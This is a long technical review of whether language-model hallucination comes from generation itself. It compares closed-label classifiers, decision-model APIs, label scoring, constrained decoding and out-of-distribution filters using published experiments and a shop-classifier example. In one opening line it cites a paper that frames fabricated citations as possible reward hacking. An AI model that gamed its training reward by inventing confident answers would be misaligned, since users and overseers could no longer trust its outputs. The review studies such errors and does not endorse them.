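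*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, the model's inability to retrieve a fact and the lack of reward for abstaining, but do not separate them by experiment. The 2026 paper compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model may know equally little in both cases, but an honest reply would be different.

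Separating the causes matters for classifiers too. A classifier that lacks information needs better inputs or more examples. But training also never rewards the shop's classifier for abstaining, because every training example has one of the four labels.

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) criticizes the division of texts into valid and invalid, and argues for degrees of hallucination. In the birthday example, a date wrong by one day counts the same as a date wrong by six months. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also note that their definition cannot handle errors that depend on unstated context, as when someone asks about phones, means landlines and gets an answer about mobiles. The shop would have the same difficulty with the message "It still doesn't work".

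Abbott argues more bluntly, in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, that the company confuses generating fluent language with generating valid statements. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that all the training text is valid, so matching the text never conflicts with producing valid statements. Real training text contains falsehoods, which Kalai and colleagues expect to cause even more errors. Abbott's distinction still identifies an advantage of classifiers, because training on correctly labelled messages directly rewards the right label and does not reward fluency.

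### Tokens as labels

Language models already contain a classifier. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, describe the last layer of a language model as a linear classifier over its vocabulary. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, its choice at each step is the token v with the largest value of

w_v · z + b_v

where z is the vector the network has computed for the text so far, and w_v and b_v are the learned weights and constant for that token. The shop's classifier scores its four labels in the same way.

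At each step, a decoder chooses from a fixed list of tokens, just as the shop's classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so neither can invent an item. But a decoder can combine permitted tokens into an invented output. For example, every digit is a permitted token, but nine of the ten possible last digits of a SNOMED CT code fail the check-digit test. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ four-token sequences. Restricting the decoder to a closed list of whole outputs rules out invalid combinations, but it can still make a poor choice at a single step, which is the only kind of error the shop's classifier can make.

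Liu, Pourreza and colleagues make use of this similarity. When an image classifier has to label something that belongs to none of its classes, they call the result the classifier's "hallucination". They take two methods for detecting such inputs and adapt them to language models. One measures how close the vector z is to the weights of the chosen token. The other measures how far z would have to move for the model to choose a different token. They average each measure over all the tokens in a reply and treat a low average as a sign of error.

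They tested the methods on multiple-choice questions about common sense, which a small Llama model answered after writing out its reasoning. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation of right from wrong answers, the first method scored 66 and the second 69, compared with 63 for a standard measure based on token probabilities. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that some tools for detecting a classifier's unsupported labels also work on generated text.

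### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

Some theorists have tried to prove that no language model can avoid hallucinating. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) attributes hallucination to making the best use of limited memory. Its theorem is about membership testing, the yes-or-no task of deciding whether an item belongs to a set, so here too the errors do not require generation.

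Another group of proofs uses computability theory. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) strengthens a 2024 result by Xu and colleagues. In the stronger version, for some set of correct answers, every possible language model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. One can show this by listing all possible programs, assigning each its own infinite set of questions, and defining the correct answer to each question as something other than that program's answer. This requires only two possible answers, so the same argument applies to any classifier with at least two labels.

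*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that such proofs treat every error as a hallucination and require infinitely many inputs. Suzuki and colleagues accept the proof but deny that it explains the errors people encounter in practice. Infinitely many inputs can together have a tiny probability. If the shop's classifier failed only on messages longer than a million characters, it would fail on infinitely many possible messages, but the shop might never receive one.

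Suzuki and colleagues then prove that the probability of hallucination can be made as small as one likes, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long the inputs will be. They attribute any hallucinations that remain a practical problem to the data or the algorithm. However, the amount of data needed could be enormous, because their proof assumes nothing about the structure of language and so cannot rely on a model learning from one message how to handle a similar one. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters. A real classifier needs far fewer examples only because messages about the same thing tend to use similar words, which doesn't help with a message unlike any of its training examples.

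## Whether generation is the source of false outputs: the experiments

Generation can in theory add errors of its own. Measuring how many it adds in practice requires keeping the model and task the same and changing only how the answer is produced. Most comparisons of classifiers with language models change several things at once. For example, *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares BERT and two related encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on film reviews, news stories and other texts, with between two and 14 labels. The encoders were about as accurate as the language models, and often more so, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. However, the encoders had been trained on at least 25,000 labelled examples for each task, while the language models were given a few at most. The results help in choosing a system, but they don't show whether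 writing the label as text caused any of the language models' errors.

### Encoders and decoders with the same training data

Weller and colleagues removed most of these differences by building Ettin, a set of paired encoders and decoders. The pairs come in six sizes: 17, 32, 68, 150 and 400 million parameters, and 1 billion. Both networks in a pair have the same number of layers and were trained on up to 2 trillion tokens of text.

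The encoders' accuracy on MNLI, the test with pairs of sentences, rose from 79.5% at the smallest size to 91.3% at 400 million parameters and 91.8% at 1 billion. The 400-million-parameter encoder did better than the 1-billion-parameter decoder. Weller and colleagues had shortened that decoder's extra training on the encoder's task because computing time was limited, and the full amount might have narrowed the gap. But on writing tasks, a smaller decoder beat a larger encoder that had extra training in predicting the next token.

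MNLI measures accuracy, not fabrication. It has only three labels, and the 400-million-parameter encoder chose one of them even for the 8.7% of sentence pairs it got wrong. The encoders also learned to fill in hidden words, while the decoders learned to predict the next word, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of producing an answer token by token.

### Decision models

On 14 September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, an early decision model with a closed output set, as a commercial product. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), says that Jev "can't" hallucinate. Almeida lists hallucinations among the things a model can produce when it writes text, and Jev doesn't write text. Almeida also says that Jev never makes type errors, such as returning a word where a program expects a number.

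Jev accepts three kinds of question, according to *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026). It answers a yes-or-no question with a number between 0 and 1, a choice with a probability for each option, and a rating with a point on a scale that the developer has described. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* says that a developer's code can use these answers directly.

OpenAI followed in October with its Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna, one of its language models. OpenAI's *Decisions* guide describes the same three uses: checking conditions, selecting from fixed options and scoring against a rubric. Willison's *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026) includes an example in which the model is given a picture of two pelicans and asked whether it contains any mammals. The model returns a probability of 0.0. The format doesn't allow added remarks, so the model can't mention a nonexistent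 dog in the background, as a chatbot might.

In *TypeSafe AI Jev*, Neely (2026) calls the absence of hallucinations "close to a definitional guarantee" when a model can return only fixed labels. Neely doesn't object to narrowing the task but points out that a decision model gives an auditor only numbers, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning gives the auditor something to read, even if the text is not a faithful record of what the network computed.

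OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) says the API is up to ten times faster than asking Luna for a written answer. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the document storage company Box, a customer, found the API about five times faster at choosing where to send 30 insurance certificates, and equally accurate. Thirty cases are too few to establish equal accuracy. If the API was wrong and Luna right on one certificate in 20, a sample of 30 would still have a 21% chance of containing no such case.

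### The same model with and without writing

Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*. They had GPT-6 Luna and OpenAI's decision endpoint decide whether a text expressed joy, sadness, anger or fear. The 12,633 texts came from ten collections of social media posts and comments in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. They asked about each text in four ways, varying the wording and the order of the emotions, which made 50,532 requests per system.

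Luna received the question and descriptions of the four emotions in a prompt that told it to reply with only the name of an emotion. The decision endpoint received the same question and descriptions, and returned a probability for each emotion. Piccolo and colleagues counted the most probable emotion as its answer. They scored both systems on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four emotions, so that a rare emotion counted as much as a common one.

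The endpoint scored 0.707 and Luna 0.706. Such a small difference could be due to chance, so Piccolo and colleagues also tested whether the two systems were equivalent. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.005 to 0.007, which rules out a gap of more than 0.01 in either direction. None of the ten collections showed a significant difference.

Luna gave nine invalid answers, meaning they named none of the four emotions or more than one. The endpoint gave four, all empty. In a later run with French instructions, it also returned refusals for two French texts. The closed format ruled out invented labels, but software that relies on the endpoint still has to handle responses without a label.

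Luna's median response time was 1,107 milliseconds, compared with 229 for the endpoint. Piccolo and colleagues had sent Luna more requests at once, which might have slowed it, so they measured again with one request at a time. Luna then took 5.4 times as long as the endpoint, which is close to Box's figure and about half of OpenAI's maximum. Both cost roughly two cents per thousand requests.

In this second measurement, Luna's answers averaged about five tokens. If each token had a 1% chance of producing an answer that wasn't on the list, about 2,500 of the 50,532 answers would have been invalid. Nine were, or about one per 28,000 tokens. But the answers were too short for errors to compound much, so the experiment can't show what happens over a page of text.

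It also leaves some doubt about how closely the two systems match. Piccolo and colleagues turned off Luna's reasoning, and OpenAI doesn't document how the endpoint computes its probabilities, so the endpoint may do more or less computation than Luna. It may just return the probabilities Luna gives the four labels. The texts were also easier than a shop's messages in one respect, because Piccolo and colleagues kept only texts labeled with exactly one of the four emotions, which meant the correct answer was always an option.

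### Ten points from training

Strands Decider 2B, an open decision model with 2 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-2B, a general language model, are a smaller pair built on the same pretrained network. Strands Decider scored 0.669 and Qwen3.5-2B scored 0.571. The decision model was significantly better on six of the ten collections and significantly worse on none. These results at first seem to show that the output format matters a great deal.

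But the two models were also trained differently after they split. Qwen3.5-2B was trained to follow instructions. Strands Decider has a small set of extra weights, trained partly to imitate the outputs of Qwen3.5-4B, a model twice its size. It also has an added layer that converts the network's internal vector into one probability per option.

To separate the effect of the format from that of the training, Piccolo and colleagues applied the format to Qwen3.5-2B without the training. Their method, label scoring, computes the probability of each of the four labels as the model's reply by multiplying the probabilities of the label's tokens, without having the model write anything. Software then rescales the four results so that they add up to one.

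Label scoring changed macro-F1 by 0.001 for both Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B, and Strands Decider was still 9.6 points ahead of Qwen3.5-2B. When both Qwen models wrote their answers, Qwen3.5-4B beat Qwen3.5-2B by 9.4 points, and Strands Decider did about as well as Qwen3.5-4B. Doubling the size of the model or giving it the decision training therefore raised macro-F1 by nine or ten points, while removing generation made almost no difference.

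Label scoring was faster than generating an answer. On the same hardware and with English instructions, Qwen3.5-2B took 143 milliseconds to write an answer and 84 milliseconds with label scoring. Strands Decider took 62 milliseconds.

How the scores are computed can also introduce errors. Suppose that for one of the shop's messages a decoder gives "billing" a probability of 0.5 and "account" a probability of 0.3, and that after "account" it gives "access" 0.99. Multiplying favours "billing", because 0.5 is more than 0.3 × 0.99, or about 0.30. Some designers instead average the logarithms of the probabilities over the tokens, so that long labels aren't penalised for their length. "Account access" then counts as √0.297, or about 0.54, and ranks above "billing" because its nearly certain second token raises the average. When Piccolo and colleagues averaged this way, Qwen3.5-2B scored 1.2 points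 lower than when it wrote its answers.

Emo-Jev, an earlier evaluation that Piccolo and colleagues discuss, does not establish whether the decision format lowers accuracy. Jev had an average macro-F1 of 0.629, against 0.673 for the best of five language models. However, nobody outside TypeSafe knows Jev's architecture, so a difference between Jev and another company's model cannot be attributed to the format. The average also comes from single runs and includes sentiment, sarcasm and humour as well as four emotions. On the four emotions, Jev scored 0.708 and was equivalent to Luna within one point.

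### Invalid labels and wrong labels

Label scoring completely removed one kind of error. Piccolo and colleagues had written their instructions in Italian. When they switched to English, Qwen3.5-2B gave 178 invalid answers in writing and none with label scoring. However, 178 answers are only 0.35% of the total, and their results imply that label scoring was about half a point ahead in macro-F1 with English instructions. Other weaknesses of the model hardly changed:

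| Qwen3.5-2B | Writes its answer | Label scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid answers, Italian instructions | 6 | 0 |
| Invalid answers, English instructions | 178 | 0 |
| Extra choices of the first option, Italian instructions | 10.6 percentage points | 10.3 percentage points |
| Extra choices of the first option, English instructions | 17.6 percentage points | 17.0 percentage points |
| Standard deviation of macro-F1 across the four prompts, Italian instructions | 7.3 points | 7.4 points |
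| Standard deviation of macro-F1 across the four prompts, English instructions | 7.3 points | 6.8 points |

Each emotion came first in one of the four versions of the question, so a model that ignored the order would have chosen the first option 25% of the time. Qwen3.5-2B chose it about 35% of the time with Italian instructions and about 42% with English ones, whether or not it wrote its answer. If a text is labelled "anger" because "anger" came first in the list, nothing in the text supports the label. People who hold the wider view would call that a hallucination, and generation cannot be its main cause here.

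Training may do more to reduce the preference for the first option. Strands Decider chose that option only 1.4 percentage points more often than expected. Qwen3.5-2B's preference for the first option also fell, from 11.5 to 3.9 percentage points on the German, Spanish and French texts, when the instructions were in the same language as the text.

Constrained decoding also rules out invalid labels, by blocking tokens that cannot lead to a permitted label. This can turn an invalid answer into a wrong one. Suppose a customer asks the shop to send last year's invoices to an accountant, and the right label is "billing". The decoder gives "account" a probability of 0.5, as the start of "accounting", and "billing" a probability of 0.4. The software allows "account" because it could also be the start of "account access". It then blocks "ing", which would almost certainly have come next, so the decoder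 can only continue with "access" and produces the wrong label.

The message goes to the account access team, although the decoder gave "access" a probability of only 0.01 after "account". The whole label therefore had a probability of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, far below the 0.4 for "billing". Without the constraint, the decoder would have written "accounting", which the shop's software could have detected as an invalid label.

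Label scoring would choose "billing" here, because it compares whole labels. But if "delivery" has a probability of 0.02 and "returns" 0.01, the four labels add up to 0.435, and the rescaling raises "billing" to 0.4/0.435, or about 0.92. That figure doesn't show that the decoder gave more than half of its probability to answers outside the list.

### Errors that stay when the writing stops

In Piccolo and colleagues' experiment, valid but wrong labels far outnumbered invalid ones. Of the 2,034 test texts labelled as joy in GoEmotions, one of the collections, Jev put 306 under anger and 169 under sadness, together 23%. Luna's F1 on joy in this collection was 0.81, about the same as Jev's 0.82, although Luna wrote its answers and Jev did not.

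Some of these cases may be disagreements about the label more than misreadings of the text. GoEmotions groups many positive emotions under joy, and a model that hasn't trained on it has no way to learn that convention. An encoder trained on GoEmotions put only 126 of the same texts under anger and 40 under sadness. Piccolo and colleagues think the convention could explain the difference but cannot prove it.

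The choice of training data made far more difference than the output format. One encoder averaged 0.717 when its training examples came from the same collection as the test texts, and 0.553 when they came from a different one. Luna scored 0.706 without any training on the task, clearly ahead of the second version of the encoder. It might be up to four points behind the first, because that comparison is less precise than the one between Luna and the endpoint. A shop that used another company's classifier might therefore get more wrong labels than from a chatbot, even though the classifier cannot invent labels.

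The average also hides large differences between collections. The encoder beat Luna by 21 points on GoEmotions, which has almost 25,000 training texts, but Luna won by 14 points on a German collection with about 1,400. Luna had no such advantage on two other collections with similarly few training texts, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

A closed output set did not guarantee repeatable answers either. The German collection contains 1,431 texts twice, and Jev gave the two copies different labels in 1.1% of cases and Luna in 4.0%. OpenAI's endpoint, Strands Decider, Qwen3.5-2B and the encoders always gave both copies the same label. Since Qwen3.5-2B wrote its answers and Jev cannot write, repeatability doesn't depend on whether a model generates text. The software that ran Qwen3.5-2B always took the most probable next token, with no random sampling.

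Besides speed, the closed format does add a probability for every option, which Luna does not return when it writes its answer. If these probabilities are reliable, a shop could use them to send doubtful messages to a person, as Box does with its certificates. Without such a check, a wrong label can pass unnoticed. For example, the software company Datadog uses OpenAI's endpoint to score the risk of commands written by AI agents, and a low score for a dangerous command would still be a valid output.

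### Longer answers

Generation has more chances to cause errors when an answer runs to several sentences. Zhang, Press and colleagues showed this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), with models that are now old. In one task, a model had to say whether a number was prime. It usually answered before explaining, and after wrongly answering "no" it often supported this with factors that don't multiply to the number. When the researchers asked about such statements separately, ChatGPT and GPT-4 recognized most of them as false.

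A classifier with two labels could also have given the wrong "no", by returning "not prime", but it would not have produced the false factors. The model produced those to fit what it had already written, even though it could identify them as wrong. A model that works through the problem before answering may avoid both, so in this case generating more text could reduce errors.

OpenAI's Whisper, a speech recognizer, writes a transcript token by token, using both the audio and the words it has already written. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues found that some of its transcripts contained whole phrases and sentences nobody had spoken. Another type of recognizer cuts the audio into slices of a few hundredths of a second, labels each slice with a letter or a blank, then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks. In the simplest version, each label depends on the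 audio and not on the letters chosen before it, so an early mistake cannot lead to an invented sentence.

Such a recognizer can still get a word wrong, and its fixed list of letters does not by itself prevent it from outputting words that nobody said. At 50 slices per second, ten seconds of background noise could produce up to 500 letters. Whether the transcript stays empty depends on how well the recognizer has learned to label noise as blank.

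## What classifiers do when the evidence is missing or no label fits

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1 across the listed labels, but the online shop's classifier can still give every label a low probability. If it gave each label 0.25 for the summer-job enquiry, software that accepts only labels above 0.5 would pass the message to a person.

Ordinary training doesn't teach the network to split probability evenly when no label fits, because every training message has a right label. Its output on a message that fits no label is a by-product of what it learned from messages that did fit one. Suppose most training messages that mention students came from students who couldn't log in to claim a discount. The network could then give the summer-job enquiry a 0.9 probability of "account access" just because it mentions students.

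### Confidence far from the training data

In some networks, confidence rises simply because an input is extreme. Take a classifier with two labels that computes each score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the input, with no constant added. If the score for one label is 0.5 higher than for the other, softmax gives it a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62

Multiplying every number in the input by ten also multiplies the gap by ten, and the probability becomes

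1 / (1 + exp(−5)) ≈ 0.993

Scaling the input keeps its proportions the same, but the classifier now gives one label a probability close to 1, even though the scaled input may be unlike anything in the training data.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in a very common type of neural network. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay at zero, the whole network behaves like a weighted sum plus a constant. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own weights and constants. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α traces a straight line away from the origin. The line can't re-enter a region it has left, because the regions are convex, so it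 must eventually stay in one region for good. From then on, the score for label k is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are that region's weights and constant for the label. As α grows, the constants stop mattering, the gaps between the scores keep widening and the highest probability approaches one. The exceptions are inputs for which the leading labels tie exactly and networks that have identical weights for two labels in some region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable after normal training.

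Adjusting the output afterwards doesn't solve this. Dividing all the scores by a fixed number (temperature scaling) only means that α has to be larger. Rejecting unconfident predictions doesn't help, because these predictions are confident. Radial basis function networks avoid the problem because each training example adds to the scores by an amount that fades with distance. Far from every example, all the scores are close to zero, so each of the K labels gets a probability of about 1/K.

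The theorem doesn't apply directly to pictures, because pixels have a maximum brightness, so a picture can't be scaled without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on ordinary pictures and blurred random noise. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and averaged its highest probability over several kinds of picture. An even split across the ten labels would give each a probability of 0.10.

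| Pictures shown to the network | Ordinary training | Training with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100, similar photographs of other things | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |

The last column shows their remedy. Noise images made up half of each training batch, and training pushed the network towards giving every class equal probability on the variant of each noise image that drew the most confident prediction. This eliminated the overconfidence on noise and greatly reduced it on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. It made no real difference on classrooms or on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training data but mostly show other things. A deployed classifier probably meets inputs like these more often than it meets noise.

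The theorem also doesn't carry over directly to the shop's classifier, because BERT rescales its vectors in every layer, which limits their size, and a message can't be multiplied by ten. Only experiments can show whether text classifiers are confident without evidence.

### Bicycles with missing parts

Ordinary inputs can also cause difficulty. Kayhan and colleagues collected ordinary photographs of bicycles in which only some of the 22 parts are missing. The table shows how often four systems reported parts that were present and parts that were missing, regardless of where in the picture they placed them.

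| System | Present parts reported | Missing parts reported |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 99% | 79% |
| YOLOv3 | 95% | 77% |
| Faster R-CNN | 92% | 32% |
| Image classifier without boxes | 91% | 32% |

The annotators had also marked where each missing part would have been. RetinaNet and YOLOv3 each reported about 20% of the missing parts in a box that closely matched the expected place, and Faster R-CNN did so for 14%. When a slight overlap counted as a match, the figures were 62%, 64% and 28%. Some of the boxes that overlapped only slightly may have been neighbouring parts with the wrong label, but the close matches look more like a detector predicting a part because one is usually there.

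Kayhan and colleagues suspect that the detectors report missing parts because they rely on position and surroundings. The bicycles in the collection stand in similar poses, and the average positions of their parts form a recognizable bicycle. A detector could therefore learn that a saddle goes above the frame and between the wheels, and report one there even when it is missing. Training would have done little to discourage this, because it used only parts that were present, including thousands of saddles, and no examples labeled as missing a saddle. Kayhan and colleagues left the effect of context for future work, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

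Some of the reports may also have been right. Of all the parts, 19.5% were absent and another 14% were hidden, so hidden parts make up about two fifths of the "missing" ones. Some of these were only partly covered, and an image showing half a pedal contains some evidence that the pedal is there. Kayhan and colleagues also don't give the minimum confidence for a report to count, and a low threshold would raise every figure in the table.

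Even so, forced choice can't explain these results, because object detectors are free to report nothing and the classifier without boxes could answer "no" for each part. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN had similar scores on the usual measure of detection, yet one reported more than twice as many absent parts as the other.

### Pictures with nothing to find

Wu and colleagues tested detectors on pictures that contained none of the objects on the detectors' lists. One set of 1,000 pictures showed things similar to the listed objects, and another 1,000 showed quite different things or empty backgrounds. The researchers had found listed objects in older test sets of this kind, so they used software to screen out such objects, which means every detection should be false.

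A YOLOv10 detector trained on BDD-100K, a collection of driving scenes, produced 701 detections in the first set and 666 in the second. Faster R-CNN produced 4,210 in total, and RT-DETR, a newer type of detector, produced 4,365. Wu and colleagues counted every detection with a confidence above 0.25, so not all of these were confident mistakes. YOLOv10's average confidence on the first set was only 0.46. A higher threshold would have removed many of these detections, but also some detections of real cars and pedestrians.

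Their main remedy was to collect about 2,000 pictures of things that resemble the listed objects and train the detector further to treat them as background. They also added a filter that compares each detection with known examples and discards any detection that differs too much from them.

| YOLOv10 for driving scenes | False detections, similar things | False detections, other pictures |
|---|---|---|
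| Original | 701 | 666 |
| With the filter | 363 | 371 |
| With further training | 133 | 85 |
| With both | 80 | 47 |

Wu and colleagues emphasize that both measures together removed 91% of the false detections. Further training alone removed 84%, and the filter alone removed 46%. The detector's score on ordinary driving scenes fell by about one point. On another collection of photographs, the combination removed only 72% of Faster R-CNN's false detections, so the 91% figure does not hold for every detector.

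The remedy also works on specific mistakes, but only after someone has noticed them. The driving detector often labelled horses as pedestrians. After training on 100 pictures of horses, it still falsely reported about 300 pedestrians in a test set of horse pictures, but that was down from more than 1,000, a large improvement for little work.

Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that detectors rely on context. A detector trained on everyday photographs often reported birds in pictures with trees, and heat maps of its internal activity were brightest on the vegetation and on edges. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to report a bird when it found either a bird's features or its usual surroundings. After the further training, the heat maps concentrated more on the objects. Heat maps show only where activity is strong, so removing the trees and running the detector again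 would be a more direct test of whether it relies on them.

### Text with the evidence removed

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) ran a test of that kind on text in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly deleted the word that mattered least to a model's confidence, stopping before its answer changed. One of their models answered questions by selecting words from a paragraph. Asked what Nikola Tesla had spent an investor's money on, it selected "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When they cut the question to the single word "did", it selected the same words with a confidence of 0.91.

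Questions for this model could be cut to an average of 2.3 words. People's F1 score fell from 81 on the original questions to 32 on the shortened ones. A second model judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the second sentence could be cut to an average of 1.5 words. For pairs where it did follow, people's accuracy fell from 76% to 28%, but the shortening was designed to leave the model's answers unchanged.

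The Tesla example is weaker than it looks. The model still had the paragraph, and there are few other questions to ask about a paragraph on how Tesla spent some money, so its answer was a sensible guess. In a stronger example, the paragraph gave the practice grounds of two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, and the question was where the Broncos had practised. Once the researchers deleted "Broncos", nobody could tell which team the question was about. The deletion made almost no difference to the model's output, which was still the Broncos' ground, at a confidence of about 0.9.

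These models are older than BERT. The procedure also searches for deletions that leave confidence high, so random deletions might have lowered it more. Feng and colleagues tried a remedy like the one for noise images: they trained the models to spread their probability evenly over answers to shortened texts. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. The shortest questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, but the shortest sentences grew only from 1.5 to 2.2 words, and two words are rarely enough to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

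A more drastic version of the experiment removes one of the two sentences. In tests such as SNLI, a classifier receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Without the premise, the question has no answer. Yet on six of the ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), classifiers given only the hypothesis did significantly better than always guessing the most common label.

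Encoders do this too. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier that received only hypotheses chose the right label for 72% of a set from SNLI, where guessing would be right about a third of the time. The same classifier was right on 88% of a set that GPT-4 had written. Certain words give the label away. The study measures this as

p(label | word) = (hypotheses with the word and the label) / (hypotheses with the word)

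Suppose writers who have to contradict a sentence often start with "nobody". If 95 of the 100 hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions, a classifier that labels all 100 as contradictions will be right 95% of the time, even if it never receives the sentences the hypotheses were written about.

These results show that high accuracy on such a test is poor evidence that a classifier compares the sentences. They don't prove that a classifier given both sentences ignores the first, because the researchers trained theirs on hypotheses alone. If hallucination means unsupported assertion, even the 72% of labels that were right would count, since nothing in the input showed how the sentences were related. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains an encoder called ELECTRA on hypotheses alone, to help reduce the dependence of a classifier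 that sees both sentences on clues in the hypothesis.

### Adding a "none of these" label

Defenders of classifiers can reply that all this is a design fault with a known fix. If the shop gets messages that fit none of its four labels, it should add a fifth.

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, tested the use of an "out of scope" label on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, such as asking for an account balance. The test set has 4,500 requests that belong to one of 150 categories and 1,000 that belong to none. They trained the encoder RoBERTa on 15,250 examples, 250 of them labeled "out of scope". It correctly classified 96.0% of the requests that fitted a category, but it marked only 58.1% of the others as out of scope and gave each of the remaining 419 one of the 150 labels.

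Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, received only the list of labels, including "out of scope", and no training examples. It caught 85.6% of the requests that fitted no category but correctly labelled only 89.2% of those that did fit one. The F1 scores imply that RoBERTa wrongly rejected about 11 of the 4,500 valid requests and Haiku about 158, so Haiku's advantage comes partly from rejecting more requests of both kinds. RoBERTa might have caught more with a lower threshold for choosing "out of scope", but Rodrigues and Vas tested it at only one setting.

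If a shop receives 10,000 messages a month and 500 of them fit no label, a catch rate of 58% would reduce the number given an unsupported label from 500 to about 210.

The "none of these" label is harder to learn than the others because the messages it covers have little in common. Billing messages share words such as "refund" and "charged", whereas job enquiries, marriage proposals and recipes are alike only in not being about the shop's four subjects. A few hundred examples can't represent every kind of message that falls outside those subjects.

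Other methods do better. *DROID* (2025) describes a detector for unfamiliar requests, which its developers tested on bank customers' questions of 77 types. They treated some types as known and the rest as unknown, and trained the detector with 100 unrelated texts and 100 synthetic ones as examples of what to reject. With a quarter of the types known and most of the training data labelled, the detector had an F1 of 94 on the unknown questions. Three quarters of the test questions were unknown, so calling every question unknown would have scored about 86. The result with three quarters of the types known is more impressive, because the detector scored 88 when calling everything unknown would have scored only about 40. The results are also encouraging because the unknown questions came from bank customers too, and so resembled the known ones.

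A classifier that rejects a message still can't give it a label it wasn't trained on. In another test, Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on 75 of the CLINC150 categories and gave it requests from the other 75. It scored 0% because it couldn't return the right labels. Haiku scored 93.9% when given the new list. Rodrigues works for a company whose customers each need their own list of labels, which favours language models. For a shop whose four labels rarely change, being unable to return new labels matters less than failing to reject messages that fit none of the four.

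Some systems lack a "none of these" option deep inside the network. Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026), in *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, studied detectors whose users type in what they want to find. When prompted to find a tractor in a picture of a golden retriever, one popular detector put a box labelled "tractor" around the dog with high confidence. The mistake usually disappeared when the prompt also included something that was in the picture, such as grass, but adding more absent things didn't help.

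Ruis and colleagues trace the error to attention layers, in which each part of the picture takes in information from the words of the request. A softmax sets the weights on those words, so they must add up to one. If "tractor" is the only word available, information about tractors spreads through the whole picture, including the dog. One version of a detector called LLMDet averaged 2.4 false detections per picture for each absent object in a request. Standard tests had hidden the problem because almost every picture in them contains at least one of the requested objects.

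Their repair needs no training. They added a few neutral tokens to the request to absorb surplus attention, and discarded any detection that matched one of these tokens. They then raised the confidence threshold until a detector made only one false detection for every 20 requests for an absent object, and measured how well it still found objects that were present. A small version of LLMDet scored 0.14 without the extra tokens and 0.33 with them. It had scored 0.46 when false detections on pictures without the requested object didn't count, so the repair recovered more than half of the loss. Most of the remaining errors confused similar categories, such as a Labrador labelled as a cocker spaniel. Neutral tokens do little to prevent these ordinary misclassifications.

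### Filtering out unfamiliar inputs

Instead of adding a label, designers can put a filter after the classifier to reject inputs that look unfamiliar. The simplest filter rejects an input when the probability of its predicted label is low. Researchers often judge a filter by setting it to accept 95% of familiar inputs and counting how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts.

By this measure, simple filters accept many unfamiliar texts. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) tests a BERT classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. With the best method overall, the filter accepted 69% of reviews from Yelp and Amazon. Many of those weren't mistakes, since a glowing restaurant review is positive. The average over all unfamiliar texts was 55%, which implies about 41% for texts that weren't reviews, such as factual questions. A good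 filter should reject these, because a question about the height of a mountain is neither positive nor negative.

The problem persists in larger networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) applies four simple filters to 14 image classifiers. The filters accepted between 45% and 86% of the pictures in the hardest unfamiliar set, with the lowest rate on one of the largest networks. They also accepted most unfamiliar texts when applied to BART, a language model trained to compare pairs of sentences.

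That paper's title suggests a reason. A low probability shows that the classifier's scores are close together, which can happen with a familiar input. A filter might therefore reject the ambiguous message "It still doesn't work", even if the shop gets such messages every day. But it would accept the summer-job enquiry if the word "students" had pushed the probability of "account access" to 0.9.

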